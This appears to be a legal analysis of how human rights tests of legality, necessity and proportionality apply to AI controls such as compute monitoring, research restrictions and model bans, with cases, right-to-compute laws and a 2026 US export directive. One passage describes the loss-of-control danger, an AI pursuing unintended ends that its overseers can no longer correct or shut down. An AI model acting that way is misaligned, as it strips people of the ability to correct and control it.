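# International human rights tests of legality, necessity and proportionality applied to AI risk controls

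## The human rights tests and the AI controls they would judge

International human rights law lets governments restrict most rights only if the restriction rests on a clear law (legality), serves a purpose that the relevant treaty permits (a legitimate aim), goes no further than that purpose requires (necessity) and does no more harm to the right than good to the public (proportionality). Courts and UN committees developed these conditions largely in cases about surveillance, censorship and protest. Some governments, researchers and campaigners now want controls meant to prevent an AI catastrophe: monitoring of the computing power that large AI systems need, restrictions on research, and bans or pauses on whole classes of AI models. If such a control restricts a right that a treaty protects, it must meet the same conditions.

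### The treaties and who interprets them

Three treaties matter most. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, protects life, privacy, expression, assembly and other civil rights, and 175 states had joined it by December 2025. Its companion, the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), covers work, health, education and science. In article 15, states undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention on Human Rights or ECHR, is a regional treaty that protects many of the same civil rights as the ICCPR and has a court to rule on alleged violations.

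A treaty binds only the states that join it. China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, and neither China nor the United States can join the ECHR, which is open only to members of the Council of Europe and to the European Union. The duties fall on governments, so an AI company cannot breach the ICCPR. But a government can breach it by failing to protect people from what a company does, because article 2 obliges each state both to respect the Covenant's rights and to ensure them. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation.

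The states that have joined the ICCPR elect the Human Rights Committee's eighteen experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The Committee reviews reports from governments and issues general comments, which are its published interpretations of particular rights. It also considers complaints from individuals against states that have accepted an optional protocol to the treaty. None of this has the force of a court judgment, but it has some influence. In *Article 19*, written for the advocacy group Justice Initiative just after the Committee finished its general comment on free expression, Coliver expected courts to give the comment strong weight. Coliver thought it would matter most in the Middle East and Asia, which had no regional human rights court. A separate Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does similar work for the other covenant.

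The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has more power. Anyone who claims to be the victim of a violation by a member state can apply to it after exhausting domestic remedies, and article 46 obliges states to abide by final judgments in cases to which they are parties. A judgment against Germany does not formally bind France, but the Court usually follows its own earlier rulings, so other governments have good reason to read them. The Court also leaves national authorities some latitude in judging what is necessary. This latitude is called the "margin of appreciation", a phrase the Council of Europe added to the Convention's preamble in 2021.

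### Limiting a right and suspending it

A few rights can never be restricted. The standard examples are freedom from torture and freedom from slavery, since the ICCPR contains no clause that a government could invoke to justify either practice. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) puts the freedom to hold opinions in the same class, and expressly includes scientific opinions. A state could therefore never punish a researcher for believing that some dangerous method of building AI would work. But explaining the method to others is expression, which states may limit.

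States ordinarily restrict a right through limitation, which leaves the right in force and requires the state to justify the particular restriction. They can do this in peacetime and without a formal declaration. Derogation is a formal, temporary suspension of some treaty rights during an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Article 4 of the ICCPR and article 15 of the ECHR allow it only as far as the situation strictly requires, and the state must notify the other parties to the ICCPR or, under the ECHR, the Council of Europe. Both treaties prohibit derogation from certain rights, including freedom from torture and the protection against retroactive criminal law, but allow it for privacy and freedom of expression.

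A state may be allowed to limit a right that it may not suspend. For example, the ICCPR forbids any derogation from freedom of religion, but article 18 allows ordinary limits on religious practice to protect public safety, order, health or morals.

### The Siracusa Principles

Neither UN covenant explains what makes a limitation "necessary". The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) is an attempt by outside experts to explain this for the ICCPR in a long series of numbered rules. The principles grew out of worry about emergency powers. The American association of the International Commission of Jurists, a lawyers' organisation, had long observed governments declaring martial law or a state of emergency on a pretext in order to repress their people, according to the page introducing the Commission's *Siracusa Principles on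 the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984). The association brought 31 specialists in international law to Siracusa, Italy, where they met from 30 April to 4 May 1984.

The Netherlands then sent the text to the UN. The catalogue record for the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 84/08/24 from the Permanent Representative of the Netherlands* (1984) gives a date of September 1984 and a document number from 1985, which probably explains why authors cite the Principles under both years. Becoming a UN document did not give the Principles legal force, and no state has ratified them.

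The Siracusa Principles have gained influence through use. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws on them alongside general comments and court rulings to explain what the ICCPR's privacy article requires. Temple University's *The Tradition of Human Rights Limitation Conditions and Safeguards in International Law*, a briefing for negotiators of a UN cybercrime treaty, calls them influential and bases its account of the test partly on them. A government would not breach the ICCPR merely by rejecting one of the principles, but the same rule often appears in a source with more authority.

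Principle 12 places the burden of justifying a limitation on the state. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34 similarly requires the state to demonstrate the legal basis for restricting free expression. Paragraph 35, which the Resource Centre on Media Freedom's *General comment No. 34 on Article 19 ICCPR* quotes, goes further and requires the state to show "in specific and individualized fashion the precise nature of the threat". For privacy, OHCHR also places the burden on the authorities.

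This allocation is awkward for a government worried about AI, because it has to justify a restriction and may have to do so before any harm has occurred, while the companies it wants to control hold much of the technical evidence. A researcher, for example, does not have to prove that a paper is harmless to keep the right to publish it.

### The test in order

Temple University stresses that the conditions are cumulative, so a restriction that fails one is unlawful even if it meets the others. A court or committee can work through the conditions as six questions.

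1. Is there an interference, meaning a state act that restricts a right? The threshold is low. In the view of OHCHR, collecting and keeping communications data interferes with privacy even if no official ever looks at them. An interference is not yet a violation. It obliges the state to answer the remaining questions.

2. Is there a clear law? People must be able to find it and adjust their conduct to it. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that the law may not hand officials unfettered discretion, so a statute can exist, and officials can obey it to the letter, and the restriction can still fail here.

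3. Does the restriction pursue a permitted aim? The aims differ from article to article, and under the ICCPR's article on expression a state may not borrow one from elsewhere in the treaty.

4. Is it necessary? It has to answer what the UN Economic and Social Council text calls "a pressing public or social need", and no milder measure may be enough. The Human Rights Guide, an online explainer, gives a homely example. Two groups with opposing opinions want to gather at the same time and place. Before banning either gathering, the police must consider whether a minimum distance between them, or more officers, would let both go ahead. A measure must also have some chance of working, according to OHCHR.

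5. Is it proportionate? Even the mildest measure that works may cost too much. Here the decision-maker weighs the harm to the right against the public benefit, and a restriction that empties the right of its content fails regardless of the benefit.

6. Can the people affected challenge it? Article 2 of the ICCPR and article 13 of the ECHR both require an effective remedy for violations, and principle 8 of the Siracusa Principles extends the point to every limitation: someone must be able to contest its abuse.

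Lawyers differ on how necessity relates to proportionality. The Siracusa Principles make proportionality part of the definition of "necessary". Temple University instead treats necessity as one component of proportionality, alongside suitability (whether the measure is a sensible means to the aim) and a final balancing of the right against the measure's purpose. The choice between these approaches changes little in substance, but keeping necessity and proportionality separate makes it easier to see where an argument about AI goes wrong.

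The size of the danger mostly bears on questions 3 to 5. A credible risk of mass death could easily count as a pressing need, and it weighs heavily in any balance. But it does not make a vague statute clear or justify leaving a company or a researcher with nowhere to complain. A government with a very strong case about the risk could therefore still lose because of how its statute is drafted.

### Where the treaty texts differ

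The six questions are a composite. The articles most relevant to AI controls contain different parts of them.

| Provision | Right | Legal basis | Permitted aims | Further standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, article 17 | Privacy, home, correspondence | Not "unlawful" | None listed | Not "arbitrary" |
| ICCPR, article 19(3) | Expression | "provided by law" | Rights or reputations of others; national security; public order; public health or morals | "necessary" |
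| ECHR, article 8(2) | Private and family life, home, correspondence | "in accordance with the law" | National security; public safety; economic well-being; preventing disorder or crime; health or morals; rights of others | "necessary in a democratic society" |
| ECHR, article 10(2) | Expression | "prescribed by law" | National security; territorial integrity; public safety; preventing disorder or crime; health or morals; reputation or rights of others; confidential information; authority of the courts | "necessary in a democratic society" |
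| Economic and social covenant, article 4 | All rights in that covenant, including scientific freedom | "determined by law" | General welfare in a democratic society | "compatible with the nature of these rights" |

Unlike the other provisions, Article 17 of the ICCPR lists no permitted aims and does not mention necessity. It prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. The Human Rights Committee reasoned that even an interference authorised by national law can be arbitrary if it is unreasonable. In *Toonen*, a complaint against Australia, it then held that a reasonable interference is one that is necessary in the circumstances and proportional to its end. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (OHCHR, 2018) reports that human rights bodies have consistently read the two adjectives as requiring legality, necessity and proportionality. The text gives some support to a government's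 objection that it agreed to two adjectives and not to a full test, but the objection is weak before a Committee that has decided complaints on the wider reading for decades.

The ECHR's phrase "in a democratic society" does not appear in article 19(3) of the ICCPR, although the ICCPR uses it for assembly and association. The Siracusa experts held that where the phrase appears, the state must also show that the limitation does not impair the democratic functioning of society. Public safety, perhaps the most natural aim to cite for a rule against dangerous AI, is listed in both ECHR articles but not in article 19(3). Under the ICCPR, a state that censored a technical paper would therefore have to plead national security, public order, public health or the rights of others.

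The wording on scientific freedom is the loosest. The UN General Assembly text allows limits that promote "the general welfare", which could cover almost any safety measure, and does not use the word "necessary". Temple University nevertheless finds the usual conditions there, but it relies on another expert document, the Limburg Principles of 1986, so the strict test for research comes more from interpreters than from the treaty.

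### The dangers and the three controls

Neither the three treaties nor the Siracusa Principles mention AI. The 2018 OHCHR report does, but as a technology that states and companies use to watch, profile and manipulate people. The controls considered here are state restrictions on AI meant to protect people, so applying the test to them means reasoning by analogy from cases about other subjects.

Advocates of the controls are mainly concerned with three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends that nobody intended and the people responsible for it can no longer correct it or shut it down. The second is weapons, where a model gives an untrained person the help needed to make, for example, a biological or chemical agent. The third is a large cyberattack, in which AI finds and exploits flaws in the software that hospitals, banks or power grids depend on. Weapons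 and cyberattacks involve a human attacker and resemble threats that courts already know from terrorism and crime. Loss of control may involve no attacker, which makes it harder for a government to name the aim of the controls.

Compute monitoring means collecting information on who uses large amounts of AI computing power, where and for what. It appeals to regulators because training the most capable models takes many specialised chips, which are far easier to track than ideas. A law could require chip sellers to record their buyers, or cloud companies (which rent out computing power) to identify their customers and report any job above a set size. How intrusive the monitoring is depends heavily on its design. A yearly total for each data centre reveals little about anyone, while inspecting what a customer is running could expose personal data, trade secrets and unpublished research. In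 OHCHR's view, a state that regulates a cloud provider owes human rights protection to the people whose information the state would access through that provider.

Restrictions on research limit what people may investigate or what they may tell others. A state could require a licence for certain experiments, insist on reviewing papers before publication, or forbid researchers to share particular methods. It could also bar them from publishing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy. Some of these rules restrict laboratory work and others restrict speech, so a statute that combines them may have to satisfy both the ICCPR's article on expression and the ICESCR's protection of scientific freedom.

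A model ban is a legal prohibition on developing, possessing, releasing or using a class of AI systems, and a pause is a temporary ban. The legislature could define the class by the computing power used in training, which is measurable but only loosely related to danger, or by what a model can do, which is more closely related to danger but harder to establish in advance. The stage at which a ban applies matters as much as the class, because a ban on release still lets a company build and study a system privately, while a ban on development stops the work before anyone knows what the system would have been able to do. A pause also needs a rule for when it ends, either a date or a safety condition, since without one it is hard to tell from a permanent ban.

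## Which rights AI controls restrict, and who can claim them

Human rights law applies to an AI control only if the control restricts a right in the relevant treaty and someone entitled to complain holds that right. The size of the control is a poor guide to whether it meets these conditions. A cap on the size of training runs could cost a developer billions of dollars without giving it a claim under the ICCPR, which protects individuals and has no article on property. A modest rule requiring cloud providers to name their customers could interfere with the privacy of thousands of people.

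### Companies and individuals as claimants

Only individuals can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, so a company cannot, though a person behind it sometimes can. In *Singer v. Canada* (1994), a Montreal shopkeeper challenged a Quebec law against English-language signs, and Canada replied that any right at stake belonged to his company. The Committee held that freedom of expression is tied to the person, and found a violation. An engineer whom the state forbids to publish could make the same argument, but a shareholder complaining of lost revenue would have a much weaker case.

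The ECHR is open to a wider range of applicants. Article 34 allows applications from "any person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals", and a private company counts as a non-governmental organisation. An AI developer based in London or Paris could therefore bring a case against its government at the European Court of Human Rights.

A claimant's location matters at least as much as its legal form. China has ratified neither the ICCPR nor its complaints procedure. The United States has joined the ICCPR but not the complaints procedure, so a researcher in California cannot bring a case to the Human Rights Committee, even though the ICCPR binds the US government. The United Kingdom has not accepted the procedure either, but people there can apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

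### Data on a shared server

The most useful judgment on computers and company privacy is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013). In January 2003 the tax office in Bergen told the holding company Bernh Larsen that it would audit the company's 2001 accounts. In March 2004 the auditors demanded a copy of everything on the server that held those accounts. Another company, Kver, owned the server, and Bernh Larsen only rented space on it. Other firms in the building also used it, and people working for all of these companies kept private emails there.

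Bernh Larsen gave the auditors passwords and explained how to find its own documents, but both it and Kver refused to provide a full copy. The companies and the auditors compromised on a backup tape, which officials sealed pending the companies' complaint. The tape held 112,316 files, and Norway did not dispute that only a small part of them was relevant to the audit. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the demand by four votes to one. The majority reasoned that when companies share an archive without clear divisions, auditors should not have to depend on the taxpayer to point out the relevant files.

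Norway argued before the European Court of Human Rights that there had been no interference, because only natural persons have a private life, the officials had not entered the offices without permission, and Bernh Larsen had consented to the copy. The Court rejected this. It held that the companies had a legal duty to comply, and that imposing this duty interfered with their "correspondence" and their "home", which the Court interprets to include business premises. The Court did not decide whether Norway had also interfered with anyone's private life, because no employee had complained. But it let the companies rely on their interest in protecting their staff when it judged whether the measure was justified.

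The companies lost on that question, by five votes to two. The majority thought that copying the entire server called for strict scrutiny, but that Norway had a wider margin of appreciation because the measure was aimed at companies rather than an individual. The safeguards were decisive. The company had a year's notice of the audit, its representatives attended the visit, and a complaint was enough to get the tape sealed. The auditors had to write a report, return irrelevant documents and delete the copy afterwards. No judge had authorised the demand in advance, but the majority thought it less serious than a criminal search, partly because refusing to cooperate had only administrative consequences. The majority also held it against the companies that they had chosen to mix their archives on a shared server.

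The dissenting judges, Berro-Lefèvre and Laffranque, thought that a power to review an archive did not include a power to take away a copy. They thought a procedure that required neither a warrant nor any suspicion of wrongdoing gave inadequate protection, and they disputed the claim that refusal carried no criminal penalty.

A commercial data centre resembles the Bergen server on a far larger scale, so the judgment applies fairly well to AI inspections, though only by analogy. An order to hand over a developer's code and training records would very probably interfere with its correspondence. The European Court did not distinguish letters from other files on the tape, so an argument that model weights are not "letters" may not succeed. The Court's reasoning about mixed archives helps inspectors less, because cloud providers normally keep their customers' data apart. The Court accepted that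 where the divisions are clear, officials should stay within the area of the company they are auditing. An inspector investigating one customer would therefore need a separate justification for copying other customers' data. If the law punished refusal with prison, inspections would also look more like the criminal searches for which the Court has demanded stronger safeguards.

*Bernh Larsen* does not settle whether lighter forms of compute monitoring interfere with a company's rights. For example, a provider that reports how many chips it runs does not disclose any files or messages. Individual customers have a stronger claim when a provider reports their names, payment details and usage logs, because the European Court has treated data about communications as private in its surveillance judgments, and individuals can rely on "private life" as well as correspondence.

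In practice, it can be hard to separate a company from an individual. Raa and Matre's *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones* describes a ruling published in April 2026. A committee of the court decided, by two to one, that tax auditors may sometimes copy a person's own phone if it probably contains business information. A startup founder who trains models from a personal account could face the same treatment, but would at least be able to complain as an individual.

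### Whether code, weights and computation are expression

Source code is the easiest case for protection as expression under article 19 of the ICCPR, which covers "information and ideas of all kinds" in any medium. Programmers write code for other people to read as well as for machines to run. The case for model weights is harder to make, because nobody can read a file of billions of numbers in the ordinary sense.

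Publishing model weights is arguably protected expression, because the researcher is passing information to other people, who can study the model, find its faults or build on it. A publisher who hopes to make money can still claim this protection. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), an electronics company wanted to receive a Soviet television signal to demonstrate its satellite dishes at a trade fair. Switzerland objected that the company's interest was purely economic. The European Court held that article 10 of the ECHR protects companies too, and that it covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as the content. The UN Human Rights Committee also counts advertising as expression.

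The counterargument is that releasing weights means distributing a working tool. The recipient can use the file without understanding anything in it, and a state that bans the release may not care about any idea it conveys. American case law partly supports both views. Federal appeals courts treated computer code as speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but the *Corley* court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order was aimed at what the program did.

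The practical power of published model weights seems too weak a reason to take them outside article 19 altogether. States also restrict blueprints and chemical recipes because of what a recipient could do with them, and those are plainly information. It is better to treat the weights' power as a reason for restricting them, which the state must then prove, than as a reason to skip the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. A court could still reasonably disagree, because the weights need only a computer to run, whereas someone has to build what a blueprint describes.

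Running a computation has a weaker claim to protection under Article 19. New Hampshire state representative Keith Ammon, who sponsored a bill on the subject, has argued that any combination of logic gates deserves protection unless the government can show a compelling interest in stopping it. Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* quotes him comparing this to the way the First Amendment protects the alphabet. But his argument would also cover payroll programs and viruses, which don't have to convey anything to anyone. Article 19 protects seeking, receiving and imparting information, and a training run inside a locked data centre does not obviously do any of these.

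Training a model may still be preparation for expression. The European Court protects journalists while they gather information, before they publish. A university group that trains a small model to report on its behavior could ask for similar protection. So could a company training a commercial product, but it would have more trouble showing that the state had restricted its expression and not just its business.

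Ordinary users have a different claim, because both treaties protect their right to receive information, even though a model has no rights of its own. Two cases about blocked websites suggest the limits of this claim. In 2014, the Strasbourg Court found that Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor, was not a victim when the authorities blocked two music sites, since he could get music elsewhere. The next year, in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey*, Akdeniz and two colleagues won a case about the blocking of YouTube, which they used for their academic work and which had no real equivalent. On that reasoning, someone who loses one chatbot but can switch to a similar one has a weak claim. Users would have a stronger claim against a ban on an entire class of models, particularly if they relied on the models for research or teaching.

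### Scientific freedom and property

If a state prohibits an experiment, the researcher may not need to argue that the experiment is a form of expression, because the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects research directly. Individuals and groups of individuals can use its complaints procedure, but only against states that have accepted the procedure. China has joined the covenant but has not accepted the procedure, and the United States has not joined the covenant. The ECHR has no article on science, so a scientist who brings a case to the European Court of Human Rights has to rely mainly on freedom of expression.

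The European system offers far more protection for property than the UN covenants, neither of which contains a general right to it. Article 1 of the ECHR's first protocol gives that right to "every natural or legal person", so it is the natural choice for a company, except against Switzerland and Monaco, which have not ratified the protocol. Seizing a developer's chips would deprive it of possessions, while forbidding it to link more than a certain number of them would control their use. Both would interfere with the right, but the protocol expressly lets states control the use of property "in accordance with the general interest", which is a looser standard than the one for expression.

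The European Court held in *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979) that the protocol protects only what people already own and gives no right to acquire more. A developer that has finished a model could therefore object to an order to delete it, but a developer that has only planned one would have to show that a ban affects something it already owns, such as its hardware. The profits it hoped to make would probably not be enough.

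### Rights that a control affects only indirectly

Many proposed controls apply to chips and data centres, several steps away from anyone's speech or private life. The 2025 *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, divides government action into three levels: infrastructure, model development and deployment. Controls on infrastructure tend to have "indirect and diffuse" effects on expression and privacy, so it is harder to establish a direct and immediate connection between a control and a restriction of rights. But because these effects can spread so widely, the group wants a particularly careful review of proportionality, including whether a less intrusive measure would work.

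The group gives the example of export controls, which can cut off computing power for people in countries that have nothing to do with the security concern. It also says that efforts to trace chips could compromise privacy if they made users' devices trackable or opened a back door into them. It adds that controls on development are more likely to have direct effects, and that vague expectations backed by heavy penalties are more likely to do harm.

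The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on expression requires a state to prove a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. The Global Network Initiative's policy brief quotes the phrase in that sense, then applies it to a different link, between the control and the harm to rights. That link matters at an earlier stage, when deciding whether the control restricts a right, and there the claimant must show that the measure affects them. A government therefore cannot use the general comment to argue that indirect restrictions are exempt from the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

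The European Court of Human Rights does not hear complaints brought on behalf of the public at large, although it relaxes this rule for secret surveillance. A cloud customer whose provider must cut off a job can point to a specific loss, as can a laboratory that loses a licence. Someone who might have used a model that no company was allowed to build can point to very little, even if millions of others are in the same position. The careful review that the group asks for may have to come from legislatures, before the control takes effect, because a court may never get the chance to conduct it.

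The strongest text for treating infrastructure as part of expression is another passage of the same general comment, which extends the test to "systems to support such communication", such as internet service providers and search engines. A data centre fits that description reasonably well once it is used to answer users' questions, but not while it is still being used to train a model.

### Right-to-compute laws

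Some American legislators want to remove this uncertainty by making access to computing a protected interest in itself. Montana was the first state to enact such a law. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. It requires restrictions on privately owning or using computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

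The Act's definition of computing covers hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, whether digital or analog. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The Act's four examples concern fraud, harmful deepfakes, nuisances caused by data centres, and risk management policies for AI-controlled critical infrastructure. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency could argue that preventing an AI catastrophe also qualifies. An earlier draft allowed only interests in "public health or safety", but the final version omits those words. The legislature also replaced a requirement for shutdown capabilities in AI-controlled infrastructure with one for a risk management policy.

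| Point of comparison | Montana's Act | ICCPR and ECHR |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the test into play | Restricting private ownership or lawful use of computing | Restricting a right in the treaty |
| Permitted purposes | Any public interest of the highest order | A closed list in most of the relevant articles |
| Milder alternatives | None may be sufficient | None may be sufficient |
| Final balancing of harm and benefit | Not mentioned | Required |
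| Clear law and effective remedy | Not mentioned | Required |
| Governments bound | Montana's state and local governments | Every state that has joined |

The Montana test is stricter about the importance of the purpose but less complete elsewhere. The larger difference is in the first row. The Act applies to measures that restrict "the common or intended use" of computing resources. A cap on training runs does this almost by definition, though it might fall outside the ICCPR entirely. Monitoring through a duty to report computing use may not restrict that use, but the treaties' privacy articles could well apply.

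The Act's key section describes restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights", which could mean either that every restriction on computing infringes those rights or that the test covers only restrictions that do. It is also unclear how much protection "lawful purposes" gives once a legislature has outlawed a particular kind of training. The Act does not affect federal law, so it would not stop Congress from banning a class of models.

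Supporters of a right to compute value it mainly for putting the burden of proof on the government. Writing for the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, Barkley and Chinault argue in *Right to Compute Explained* that the government should have to justify any restriction on lawful computing. They object to California's SB 1047, a vetoed AI safety bill, because it based duties on the scale of a system rather than on demonstrated harm. They concede that its thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but fear the precedent. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* similarly praises right-to-compute laws for keeping government to "tangible, evidence-based threats". Human rights law already puts the burden on the state, so that part is less new than it sounds. But a court that took "evidence-based" to mean harm that has already happened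 would rule out most measures against a catastrophe.

So far, the practical dispute over Montana's Right to Compute Act has been about data centre development. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, reports local officials' complaint that the Act limits the public's power to regulate unpopular development. However, the Act names data centre nuisances as a ground for intervention.

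Other states have moved more slowly. The New Hampshire House rejected a constitutional amendment on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026). It then passed Ammon's bill, which follows a model text from the American Legislative Exchange Council, the conservative policy organisation that ALEC Action is named after. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that the bill was sent to interim study and did not become law. South Carolina legislators have also introduced a similar bill. Ohio's bill passed committee on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it as of August. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 392* explains that the bill, as introduced, would protect "any person's" development and deployment of computing as well as its use. This wording would give AI companies a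 clearer claim than Montana's reference to citizens.

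## Legality and legitimate aim: a clear law made for a permitted purpose

When an AI control restricts a protected right, the government must identify a law that authorises the restriction and a purpose that the treaty permits. The purpose is usually easier to establish than the law. Few judges would doubt that a state may try to prevent mass deaths, but governments in a hurry to control a new technology tend to use statutes that legislators wrote for other problems.

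### What counts as a law

The European Court of Human Rights set out the basic test of legality in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper had prepared an article on how thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had reached the British market, while families were still suing the manufacturer. The English courts banned the article as a contempt of court, under rules that judges, not Parliament, had made. The European Court accepted that such rules can be "law" if people can find out which ones apply to their case and can foresee, to a reasonable degree and with legal advice if necessary, what may follow from a given action. English contempt law met both conditions, but the newspaper won by eleven votes to nine because the Court found the ban unnecessary.

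The judges did not require perfect certainty because they thought it could make a legal system too rigid, when "the law must be able to keep pace with changing circumstances". This reasoning gives people drafting rules for AI some leeway.

The Siracusa Principles, in the UN Economic and Social Council text, break the legality requirement into parts. Principle 15 requires a national law "of general application" that is in force when the state applies the restriction. Principle 16 rules out arbitrary or unreasonable laws, principle 17 requires clear rules that everyone can find, and principle 18 requires safeguards and effective remedies against abuse. Paragraph 25 of the UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on expression also requires a law to give the officials who enforce it enough guidance to tell which expression they may restrict.

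A regulator can still make a decision about a single company, as licensing authorities do, but the power must come from a general law that sets limits a court could enforce. The European Court of Human Rights demands more detailed safeguards for secret monitoring.

### Defining the regulated models by size or by ability

A law on AI models has to define which models it covers. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider, if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

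A threshold based on training computation does well on foreseeability because a developer has to buy or rent its computing power in advance, so it can work out before training starts whether it will cross the threshold. The developer also needs to know what to count. Two companies could report different totals for the same model if only one counted the computation used to generate training data, but a regulator can settle that in published guidance.

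But the threshold becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Two months earlier, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new statute.

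An outdated threshold is still a clear law. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more harmless models, and as training methods improve, it misses more dangerous ones, but these problems concern the necessity test. Revising the threshold too often would create a legality problem, because a developer planning a six-month training run just below it needs to know that it will not drop halfway through. If exceeding the threshold were a crime, the state could not punish training that was lawful at the time, because the ICCPR and the ECHR both prohibit retroactive criminal law.

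A capability standard is less clear. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a provider has to know what its competitors' models can do, and the standard rises as those models improve.

Courts tolerate a good deal of this vagueness, especially in laws that apply to businesses. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had been convicted of selling products, including vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell. French law defined a medicinal product partly by its function, and lower courts had disagreed about which products the definition covered. The European Court found no violation. It expected people in business to take particular care in assessing legal risks, and it thought that the manager, with proper advice, should have seen the danger of prosecution. AI developers should find that standard easier to meet, because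 they can afford better legal advice than a supermarket manager.

Lawyers can reduce uncertainty about the law, but they can't tell a developer what a model will be able to do after training, and often the developer's own engineers can't either. If a statute made it a crime to train a model capable of designing a pathogen, a developer might learn that it had committed the crime only when it tested the finished model. A ban on releasing a model that has failed a specified test avoids this problem, because the developer knows the result before deciding whether to release the model.

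It is probably best to use a numerical threshold to decide who must report and run tests, and a finding about capabilities to decide which models the state may restrict. The finding should come in a reasoned decision that the developer can appeal. A ban on developing "superintelligence" is harder to draft because there may be no finished system to test.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

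In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models by name rather than defining a class of models. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against its use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

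The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited. The first, in a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in a regulation, allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter, and BIS had already used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

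The regulation covers a limited group of countries, while the directive applied to foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic question of whether Anthropic has exported anything, since someone who uses a model over the internet sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still on the BIS website, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

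The government's best reply is that if foreign users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, giving them access is not so different from handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review disputes this because BIS does not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release of it. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country also exclude compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic, calling the legal authority "plausible". On that account, some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for cyberattack tools, but a ban on all foreign access would still need a separate justification.

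The old advisory opinions are the strongest evidence that the directive was not foreseeable. A careful lawyer advising Anthropic on 11 June would have had good reason to say that ordinary access needed no licence. However, Lutnick did not try to punish anything the company had done before the letter arrived, and the letter left little doubt about what the company had to do next. That makes the directive less unfair to Anthropic, but not to its customers, who had no warning.

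The Commerce Department did not publish the order. Soon after it took effect, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not disclosed its text, reasons or legal basis. The people who had lost access could not read the order for four days, until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It is hard to see a good reason for hiding which statute the government is using, even if there may be one for hiding the details of a security flaw.

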